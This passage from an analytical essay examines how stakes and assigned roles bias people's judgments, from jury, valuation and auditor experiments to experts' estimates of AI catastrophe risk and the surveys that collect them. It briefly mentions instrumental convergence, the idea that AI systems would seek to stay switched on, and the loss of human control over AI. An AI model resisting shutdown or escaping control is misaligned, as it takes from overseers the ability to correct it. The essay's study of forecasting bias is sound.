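In the card and basketball experiments, wishes shifted predictions much more than likelihood judgments. Here the assigned side shifted the probability of guilt about as much as the predicted verdict. The 16-point gap in the first experiment corresponds to a g of nearly 0.6, about three times the pooled estimate in the 2007 meta-analysis. But predicting a verdict is different from judging guilt, since a court can acquit someone who is probably guilty, and the students earned nothing for an accurate probability.

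The evidence from the two larger experiments is also uneven. In the first, the effect on predicted verdicts was significant only by a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. In the second, it was not significant even by that test (p = .07). The gap in probabilities was clear in the first experiment, but the ten-point gap in the second could be due to chance, given the standard errors. The higher payment made students spend nearly twice as long on their predictions but did not shrink the gap in predicted verdicts. Larger accuracy bonuses similarly failed to reduce the bias in Mayraz's price forecasts.

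Engel and Glöckner also recorded which evidence the students looked at while writing. The two sides consulted it in almost the same way, so a one-sided search can't explain the bias. They differed in how much weight they gave it. Before the case, everyone had rated the same kinds of evidence in everyday stories, such as how far to trust a witness who is 95% sure he saw someone carrying flowers. They rated the evidence again afterwards, on a scale from −500 to 500. Students on the prosecution's side lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points on average, compared with 16 points on the defence's side. Students on the defence's side lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by about 55 points, while the prosecution's side raised theirs slightly.

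When Engel and Glöckner controlled for these changes statistically, the effect of the assigned side on predicted verdicts disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that people given a side misjudge evidence they have seen, and it is hard to reconcile with Bar-Hillel and Budescu's view that wishes influence only which evidence comes to mind. A serious weakness is that the students gave the second set of ratings after predicting the verdict, so some of them may have adjusted their ratings to justify their prediction.

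In both larger experiments, students who predicted quickly showed the bias, while those who took longer did not. Careful thought may have corrected it, but the students chose how long to take, and those who were less biased to begin with may have taken longer because they found the decision harder.

### Public and private valuations

Engel and Glöckner's students no longer had anyone to please when they made their predictions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people say to a client with what they say in private. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. All four read the same information about the company. The buyer and seller published their valuations, and the agents publicly endorsed or revised them before the buyer and seller negotiated a price.

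Each agent also gave the experimenter a private valuation and was told to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had given the company. The table gives the averages in millions of dollars.

| Valuation | Buyer's side | Seller's side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers and sellers, public | 12.3 | 21.4 | 9.1 |
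| Agents, public: most the buyer should consider paying | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Agents, public: least the seller should consider accepting | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Agents, private and paid for accuracy | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The agents' private figures differed by about as much as their public ones, so strategic reporting can't explain much of the gap. The average private figure on each side was also too far from $14 million to earn the bonus. The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated the effect. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, had already argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

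This experiment is good evidence of sincere belief, but it doesn't establish that wishes produced the belief. The agents had seen the valuation made by the person they worked for and may have started from it, although the difference between the sides remained when the researchers controlled for this. The agents had also just given public advice, and defending a figure may make it easier to keep believing it. The participants were valuing a company, not estimating a probability, so the size of the gap can't be applied to stated probabilities.

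Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms in the United States. The auditors read five difficult cases and decided whether to accept a company's accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them accepted the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. When the auditors had to say what the right accounting would be, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

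The eight-point effect is modest, but the manipulation was only a line in a questionnaire, and the auditors had reason to watch for bias. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and the title of their consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias". Years of experience made no difference to their answers.

### Loyalty to a client and wanting an outcome

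A lawyer has duties to the side she wants to win, unlike someone who holds a lottery ticket on a football team. She has to look at the case from her client's point of view, find arguments for it and answer to the client for the result. These duties could make her expect a win even if she didn't care about winning. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people have given up the role and no longer have a motive to distort their views.

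Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of loyalty from that of money by paying the agents in different ways. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 in future business from the client. The private valuations were biased under all three arrangements, and the form of payment made no significant difference. In another experiment, every agent received a fixed fee. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the others, but not significantly so.

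A fixed fee therefore doesn't make an agent impartial. Concluding that money adds nothing to loyalty would require a larger study. The 56 agents were divided between two sides and three forms of payment, which left about nine people in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

Loyalty and desire are also hard to separate because loyalty can create desire. Engel and Glöckner cite unpublished experiments by Simon and colleagues, in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of a university or a student. Being assigned a side was enough to make participants want that side to win, and those who wanted it more were more biased. An experimenter could separate the two by giving some participants a client to argue for but no financial stake in the outcome, and others a financial stake but no client.

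The distinction matters to anyone who wants an impartial estimate, because cancelling an analyst's bonus would remove a desire for money, but the analyst would still have spent months building one side's case. Loyalty seems to have affected what the agents believed, though it may have changed only how the football fans bet.

### Lawyers, fund managers and analysts at work

Field studies observe professionals doing their real jobs instead of role-playing, but they don't assign sides at random. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers to forecast the results of their own cases, and the forecasts favoured the lawyers' own side. Spamann points out that lawyers can choose whom they represent. A lawyer who takes only cases she thinks she can win will be optimistic about them before she feels any loyalty to the client, and she will look biased if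 she misjudges some of them.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the bias. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only participants who were too optimistic about a ruling were those assigned a role in which they had extensive experience. Lawyers who have represented plaintiffs for years may know plaintiffs' arguments better than defendants', which would make them optimistic about a plaintiff's chances whichever side they wanted to win.

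The financial evidence is weaker. Olsen (1997), in *Desirability Bias Among Professional Investment Managers*, studied practising managers in the United States and Taiwan and concluded that they overpredict outcomes they want and underpredict outcomes they don't. The managers were experts forecasting in their own field, but like Milkov's oil explorers, they came to the study with their own wishes. A manager who expects an industry to grow will buy shares in it and then want it to grow.

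Financial analysts whose banks do business with the companies they rate have a more obvious conflict of interest. An unusually optimistic analyst may believe what she writes, or she may be helping the bank keep a client. The company may also have chosen the bank because its analyst already thought well of the company. A convincing study would follow the same analyst and company before and after a business tie that neither had sought, such as one created by a bank merger. It would also compare her recommendations to investors with her profit forecasts, which can be checked against the company's next accounts. If her recommendations became more favourable but her forecasts did not, she probably didn't believe what she was telling investors.

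## AI risk estimates and the stakes of the people who give them

Experts who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe also have stakes in the question, but no experimenter assigned them. Some work for companies that build advanced AI, some make a living studying its dangers, and some do both. Their estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the "p(doom)" of well-known people, meaning the probability they assign to an AI disaster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave 10–25%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.9%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it at effectively zero.

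Amodei and LeCun both held senior posts at companies developing AI, so working for a developer can't by itself explain why their estimates are so far apart. Lists like this are a poor guide to how stakes influence estimates, because many of the people on them give no time limit, and some mean human extinction while others mean a permanent loss of control. Survey respondents at least all answer the same question.

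### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the most recent expert medians, from a survey in May and June 2026. The institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents gave separate figures for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans.

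*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, then saw the other experts' anonymous answers and could revise their own.

The figures people still quote most come from two older projects, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and experts tried to persuade one another.

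| Survey | Outcome | Typical expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of people die in an AI catastrophe, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
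| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |

One person could consistently give most of these answers, because they concern very different outcomes. A loss of $100 billion is a catastrophe by Saeri and colleagues' definition, but it is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. Comparing safety researchers in one survey with company employees in another could therefore produce a 50-point gap unrelated to their stakes.

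Medians also don't show how much people disagree. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5%, but 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. To find any influence of stakes, researchers have to compare the estimates of people with different stakes who answered the same question.

### Breakdowns by employer and field

The best recent comparison of this kind found almost no differences. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. It compares the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, two groups at a time, on many questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20.

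This is some evidence against the common belief that people at AI companies are especially optimistic about the technology. But the questions concerned how fast AI would advance and spread, not whether it would cause a catastrophe. Most of the groups had only about 60 people, enough to reliably detect a medium-sized difference but not a small one. The groups were also defined by occupation, so "industry" includes people with very different amounts to gain, such as a researcher with shares in a leading developer and an employee with none.

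The leaders of AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, much sooner than the median expert on the panel. They have the most to gain if investors expect rapid progress, but they also know more about unreleased systems. Murphy and colleagues mention that both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament significantly underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025. A forecast of faster progress may therefore be more accurate, even if it serves the forecaster's interests.

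Field's survey is more directly about catastrophe. Most of its 111 respondents had written machine-learning papers, and about one in ten of the people invited took part. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than stating probabilities. In the table, AGI means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

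| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

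Industry professionals were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as their stakes would suggest. But the published averages imply that the industry group had only 14 people, so the 0.3 difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Industry professionals were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, although delays cost companies money.

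Safety researchers were two points less likely than industry professionals to call the risks overstated. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even though the averages imply that there were only seven safety researchers. Most of the seven came from a fellowship for people working on AI safety, which also funded the survey. People who don't think AI is dangerous rarely apply for such a fellowship.

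Field offers another explanation, that sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article. None of the readings clearly changed respondents' opinions. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

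The 2023 survey has a better check on whether safety careers produced its high figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. People who have thought so little about the subject have no career in it to protect. The medians for industry and academia were also at least 5%. However, many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so two groups can have the same median even if one is considerably more worried.

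People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an older survey of people in AI safety and governance, whose median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was about 10%. In a more recent survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%. Epoch AI describes these respondents as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Only 38% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least 10% on a similar question.

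Safety professionals also disagree with each other. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people at safety organisations. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the rest, as a commenter had correctly guessed. All these people's jobs depended on others taking AI risk seriously, so a safety career alone can't explain the difference.

In the 2022 tournament, groups whose work was more closely concerned with extinction risks gave higher estimates of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for nuclear and biological risk experts, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). There were only 15 of these specialists, and the confidence intervals for the three expert groups overlap. The pattern also doesn't hold for every question. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters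 gave a 70% chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62%.

### Stakes in both directions

The most obvious reason to give a low estimate of AI risk is financial. Shares in an AI developer may lose value if investors or regulators come to believe that its products could kill everyone. An employee without shares can still lose their job if governments halt the work. Loyalty to colleagues may also lower estimates, as may the discomfort of believing that one's own work endangers humanity.

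People who research AI risk or campaign against it depend on employers and grant-makers who think the risk is serious. Alarming estimates also attract attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew over 110 million views. Someone who sincerely wants to warn the public may also prefer a figure at the high end of what she finds plausible, as Harris and colleagues' asymmetric-loss account would predict.

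Companies may also have a commercial reason to sound alarming, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims about AI are partly marketing. That suspicion was about the speed of progress, but estimates of danger can depend on speed. Suppose two people accept the 2026 median estimates of catastrophe, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore anything in between. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and the other, a shareholder in an AI developer, gives it 80%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are then 3.6% and 8.4%. If the shareholder is confident of rapid progress because she hopes to get rich, her hopes have raised her estimate of catastrophe.

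The same shares could also make her think the 10% is too high. Nobody can tell from her shareholding alone which effect is larger.

Hardly any safety researcher wants a catastrophe the way a football fan wants her team to win. A researcher may instead want people to keep thinking that a catastrophe is possible, or want her past warnings to look sensible. If her stake raises her estimate, it probably does so through loyalty, attention or what she is willing to say in public, rather than through a desire for the outcome. Her desire to live would lower her estimate. Nearly everyone shares that desire, so it might shift all the estimates, but it can't explain much of the difference between groups.

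### People choose their employers

People choose where to work partly because of what they already believe, so groups with different stakes would give different estimates even if the stakes influenced no one. Suppose 100 researchers are choosing their first jobs, and half put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%. Of the 50 who gave the higher estimate, 40 take safety jobs and ten join product teams. Of the other 50, ten take safety jobs and 40 join product teams. If no one's estimate changes afterwards, the average is 16.4% among the safety researchers and 5.6% in the product teams, a gap of almost 11 points.

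Selection can also hide a real effect. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful may be drawn to the companies building it, and may also think it more dangerous than other researchers do. If their risk estimates start out five points higher than those of academics, and working for a developer then lowers them by five points, the two groups will give the same estimates in a survey. The similar forecasts of the occupational groups in Murphy and colleagues' panel therefore do not prove that stakes have no influence.

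Resignations also change the mix of views within a company. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost a worried employee, which may have slightly lowered the average risk estimate among its remaining staff.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In the same announcement he said he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce such risks (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). A later survey would count him as a safety specialist with a high estimate and a job that depends on the risk being real. But the new job can't have caused his estimate, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* had already listed it as 46% the year before.

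The way surveys select experts can also bias their results. Saeri and colleagues accepted experts who nominated themselves, and asked each to rate only the risks in their own area. They acknowledge that both choices may have favoured worried people. In 2023, AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by inviting every author it could find from six leading publication venues and mentioning only the future of AI progress in the invitation. About 15% took part. Anyone who recognised the organisers could still guess the subject, but only one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in it.

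Answers also depend on whether the survey mentions extinction. Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Their answers did not match the headlines about existential threats. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, since someone can think extinction is possible and worry more about something else.

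### Evan Hubinger's estimate

Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In September 2026 he publicly supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. He presented this as a personal view. He also acknowledged that researchers have no clear plan for controlling a future superintelligent AI, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Anthropic went public two months later, according to the November issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

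The case shows that people who work for AI developers do not always play down the danger in public. A senior employee said something that could have frightened investors when his employer had good reason to reassure them.

When the leader of a safety team at Anthropic puts AI risk at "more than 10%", we can't tell whether his position influenced his estimate, because we don't know what he would have said without it. He might have said 30% if working at Anthropic made him more optimistic, or 5% if leading a safety team made him more pessimistic, and his answer is compatible with both.

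His stakes also don't show whether any bias would have raised or lowered his estimate. If he held shares in Anthropic, as employees of young technology companies often do, his warning risked lowering their value. But it also made his own team's work look more important, and it may have helped the company seem honest. The timing adds little evidence, because Amodei's estimate of 10–25% was already public in 2025, so high figures from Anthropic's senior staff were not new.

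One reported case also can't show what other employees think. Hubinger's estimate became news because it was alarming and he was responding to a post that millions of people had seen. An Anthropic engineer who put the risk at 0.1% that week would have been much less likely to make headlines.

### Anonymity, payment and random assignment

Survey organisers have tried several ways to limit the influence of stakes. Saeri and colleagues say that some panellists may hold positions with commercial or policy interests in AI, but argue that anonymous answers limited the effect. Anonymity removes one reason to say something one doesn't believe, but not sincere bias. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, agents who estimated a company's value were about as biased in private as in public. Saeri and colleagues also report the ratings only in aggregate, so readers can't check whether panellists from AI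 companies answered differently.

Funding raises a similar concern. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and that two of its staff sat on the panel. Two people out of 272 can hardly have moved the averages. In response to the charge that it aims to please its funders, AI Impacts, whose organisers have links to the AI safety community, says that money for such surveys is easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents. This is AI Impacts' own account of its motives, so the survey's vague invitation and the answers of researchers who had barely thought about the subject are better reasons to trust the result.

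Murphy and colleagues tie their panellists' pay to the accuracy of their forecasts. This gives the panellists a reason to be careful when forecasting what AI will do by 2027. It gives them little reason to be careful about 2100, and no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction.

None of these surveys randomly varied the experts' stakes, their anonymity or whether they had to disclose their interests. Field randomised only the readings, and AI Impacts randomly assigned different versions of its questions. A panel could fairly easily ask half its members, chosen at random, to publish their estimates under their own names. The difference between the two halves would show how much an audience changes what experts say. Asking a random half to list their shares, salaries and grants before giving an estimate would test whether a reminder of their interests affects their answers.

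Neither experiment would measure the effect of having the interests in the first place. To measure that, researchers could survey the same employees before and after an unexpected change in the value of their shares, and compare them with employees of other developers whose shares had not changed. This comparison would still be imperfect, because shares in an AI company often rise because its technology has improved, which is itself a reason to revise an estimate of the danger.

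## What the experiments have in common and how far they apply to AI risk estimates

Nobody has randomly varied what AI experts stand to gain or lose, so the case for distrusting their estimates has to rely on experiments with other people and other questions. The table lists the main ones. A dash marks experiments with no known payment for accuracy.

| Experiment | Event | Stake | Question | Accuracy payment | Result |
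|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windschitl and colleagues, 2010 | Card draw, known odds | $1 won or lost | Prediction | 25 cents | 31 points more predictions of a card that would win money than of one that would lose it |
| Price and Marquez | Card draw, known odds | Points towards prizes | Probability | None | No effect |
| Barron | Urn with known odds | £10 | Probability | Yes | No effect after correction for hedging |
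| Bar-Hillel and Budescu | Grids and a bead jar | Money won or lost | Probability | Award for the most accurate | No rise; two of four experiments reversed |
| Bar-Hillel and Budescu | Dow Jones index | Lottery ticket | Probability | $20 for the most accurate | No effect |
| Bar-Hillel and colleagues | World Cup matches | Money if one team won | Probability | – | Higher, but a mere label had a similar effect |
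| Price | Darts contest | Team membership | Probability | None | 3 to 10 points higher for own team |
| Park and colleagues | Basketball game | Candy bar | Prediction / two-option likelihood | – | 50 points / 2 points |
| Park and colleagues | Obstacle race | Pleasant or unpleasant task | Prediction / two-option likelihood | – | 65 points / 29 points |
| Engelmann and colleagues | Tilt of a striped patch | Electric shock | Choice / confidence | €1 or €20 | Accuracy 4 points lower for dangerous patches / probability 3 points lower |
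| Harris and colleagues | Picking an apple | Imagined death of a child | Probability | – | 3 to 5 points higher for the worse harm |
| Engel and Glöckner | Theft case | Assigned side | Verdict / probability of guilt | €5 for the verdict only | 14 points / 16 points |
| Murrie and colleagues | Offenders' risk | Side that hired the expert | Risk score | – | Up to 0.85 standard deviations higher for the prosecution |

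The results differ most clearly by whether people were asked for a prediction or a likelihood judgment. Predictions nearly always leaned towards the outcome people wanted, while likelihood judgments ranged from leaning slightly away from it to shifting 29 points towards it.

Vague evidence also seems to make desirability bias possible, but it doesn't always produce it. When the experimenter supplied the odds, stakes have seldom changed the probabilities people gave. When people had to interpret evidence themselves, stakes changed their estimates in the race, the darts contest and the theft case, but not in the basketball game or the Dow Jones experiment.

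Whether the outcome was a gain or a loss explains the results less well. A threatened shock made people underestimate the danger, an imagined poisoning made them overestimate it, and the chance of losing money on a bead jar did not make them optimistic.

The largest shifts in estimates come from people who worked for one side. These people also had long, ambiguous files to read, and many of them had spent time building an argument, while participants with a lottery ticket did neither. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the difference between advocates and ticket holders comes from loyalty to a side.

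Paying people for accuracy made little difference to desirability bias in these studies. In the meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, the pooled effect of desirability on likelihood judgments in games of chance was −0.05 when experimenters paid for accuracy and 0.04 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues mention a study of debating by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, in which people persuaded themselves no less when the rewards for accuracy were larger.

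### Probabilities, written reasons and mixed panels

Experts who estimate AI risk usually give a probability, the kind of answer that wishes shift least. That is a good reason to trust a person's "20%" more than the same person's "we are all going to die." But wishes can still shift probabilities, as the race and the theft case show. Asking for a probability may also reduce the bias less when an event can happen only once. Park and colleagues cite an old suggestion by Howell and Burnett that a request for a probability makes people think about what would happen over many repetitions. A hundred arrivals of superhuman AI are much harder to imagine than a hundred replays of the end of a basketball game.

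Experts must often give reasons for their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of reasons from their panel. Having to write down reasons should restrain anyone who has no argument, but few experts on AI lack arguments. Engel and Glöckner's students were biased after spending 20 minutes writing a pleading. In the lawsuit experiments by Babcock and colleagues, listing the weaknesses of one's own case was the exercise that reduced bias. A survey that asks experts only why they chose an estimate invites them to argue for it, so it would do better to ask for the best reason why the estimate is wrong.

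Averaging estimates from a panel whose members have opposed stakes can also reduce bias, because the members' biases can cancel. They cancel fully only if the panel is balanced. Suppose wishes or loyalties add 0.3 to some members' log-odds and subtract 0.3 from the others'. If the panel is evenly split, the average log-odds are unaffected. If four-fifths of members lean upwards, the average is 0.18 too high.

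The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a rare attempt to get 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI to work together. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants for their opinions, not for what they stood to gain or lose, so the project is better evidence about their disagreement than about how personal stakes affect estimates.

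### Vague evidence, late answers and long careers

Evidence about AI catastrophe is far more ambiguous than a deck of cards, where the odds can be calculated. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts of AI progress, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Those experts could at least extrapolate from past progress. Extinction has no such record, so forecasters have more room to interpret the evidence as they would like.

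Most of these estimates also won't be checked soon. Krizan and Windschitl expected people to restrain their wishes when events would expose them, but the outcome of a forecast for 2100 will come too late to expose anyone now in mid-career. Shorter horizons help only to a limited extent when the estimates are low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if progress was rapid and 0.08% if it was slow. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, that won't show either estimate to be wrong.

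Questions about smaller harms are easier to check. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, assuming that current policies continue. Expected numbers can be added even when events are linked, so these estimates imply that at least 1.8 of the 24 kinds are expected to cause such harm. If none of them does, that will count somewhat against the panel, though one large accident could count as several kinds.

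Even then, it is unclear what a good record on near-term questions would tell us about long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. The institute expects to learn more when questions from its 2022 tournament resolve in 2030.

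The missing feedback may matter less than it seems, since weekly results did not cure the football fans of their bias.

Experts also have far more at stake than a candy bar, but the experiments give less support than one would expect for larger stakes producing a larger bias. Raising a possible loss from 10p to £5 hardly changed the bias in Engelmann and colleagues' second experiment, and lifelong fans were no more biased in their predictions than people who had just been given a runner to support.

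The length of a career may affect bias more than its pay does, but laboratory experiments are too short to show the effect of having a stake for years. In the shock experiment, the bias was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, possibly because people got used to the threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, which used losses of money, the bias grew over time, while in the other two it did not change.

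A career also influences what a person reads and whom she talks to, but experimenters usually remove this influence by giving everyone the same evidence. An expert who argues in public has another motive to believe her own case, since research cited by Engelmann and colleagues suggests that people deceive themselves partly to become more persuasive.

### Extreme harm and people who can act

Human extinction is worse than any harm an experimenter has used, and it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower experts' estimates. Experts may give higher estimates if they treat underestimating a catastrophe as the worse error, as people did in the orchard experiment, or lower ones if the thought of extinction frightens them, as happened when people expected a shock. Both effects were about three to five percentage points, and an estimate that starts at 1% can't fall by three. There is also no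 sound way to extrapolate to extinction from experiments that involved a fictional child and a brief pain.

Some experts can also influence the outcome they are estimating, by designing safety methods or advising governments. The standard experiments exclude this kind of influence. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they adopt strict rules. If she gives strict rules a 50% chance, her overall estimate is 12.5%. If she is working on those rules and gives them an 80% chance, it is 8%. A reader who sees only the 8% can't tell whether the 80% behind it comes from hope, knowledge of the politics, or both.

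A forecaster's plans may also mislead her. Chen and colleagues review research on the planning fallacy, in which people forecast their own work from their plans and neglect how similar plans turned out before. Rewarding people for finishing quickly made their forecasts more optimistic, because it drew their attention to the plan. A safety team at an AI company could overrate its methods in the same way, by focusing on its plan, whether or not its members owned shares.

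Survey designers can reduce this problem by asking for separate estimates under different policies, which keeps experts' hopes about which policy wins out of their answers. Saeri and colleagues did so, and their experts judged that practical countermeasures would reduce the severity of harm. Even with these countermeasures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five kinds of risk, including dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power.

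Warnings can change the outcome too. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. An expert's high estimate could also prompt such rules, and the estimate would then turn out to be too high.

### How far a bias could move an estimate

The pooled effect on stated probabilities in the 2007 meta-analysis was 0.2 standard deviations. We can apply this to a small probability by working in log-odds, as Mayraz's model does. If experts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is only an assumption, the effect is a shift of 0.3 in log-odds. An upward shift multiplies the odds by 1.35 and raises a probability of 5% to about 6.6%, while a downward shift lowers it to about 3.8%.

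The real spread is probably wider. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the distribution of 1,321 answers to one version of the extinction question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation in log-odds can't be calculated directly, because an answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, but it can be roughly estimated from the upper half of the answers. The distance from 5% to 70% is 3.79 in log-odds. In a normal distribution, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the estimated standard deviation is 3.79 divided by 1.645, or about 2.3.

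| Shift applied to an estimate of 5% | If the standard deviation is 1.5 | If it is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations (half the pooled effect) | 4.3% or 5.8% | 4.0% or 6.2% |
| 0.2 (the pooled effect) | 3.8% or 6.6% | 3.2% or 7.7% |
| 0.6 (Engel and Glöckner's assigned sides) | 2.1% or 11.5% | 1.3% or 17.3% |

The first row is arguably the fairest use of the pooled effect, because that effect mostly comes from comparing people who wanted opposite outcomes. The other rows apply the full difference between those two groups to one person.

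These figures depend heavily on the choice of scale. Measuring a shift in standard deviations assumes that wishes change estimates more on questions where people disagree more, which nobody has established. Suppose instead that the typical effect is a move from 50% to 54%, which is 0.16 in log-odds. The same shift in log-odds would raise an estimate of 5% to 5.8%, while adding four percentage points would raise it to 9%. The experiments mostly concerned probabilities far above 5%, so we can't tell from them which conversion is right.

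A bias can grow when an expert breaks the risk into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Six steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, have a product of 1.6%. If a bias raises each answer by 0.3 in log-odds, to 57.4%, the product more than doubles to 3.6%. An equal downward bias lowers each answer to 42.6% and the product to 0.6%. In the upward case, the product shifts by about 0.85 in log-odds, nearly three times the shift in a single step.

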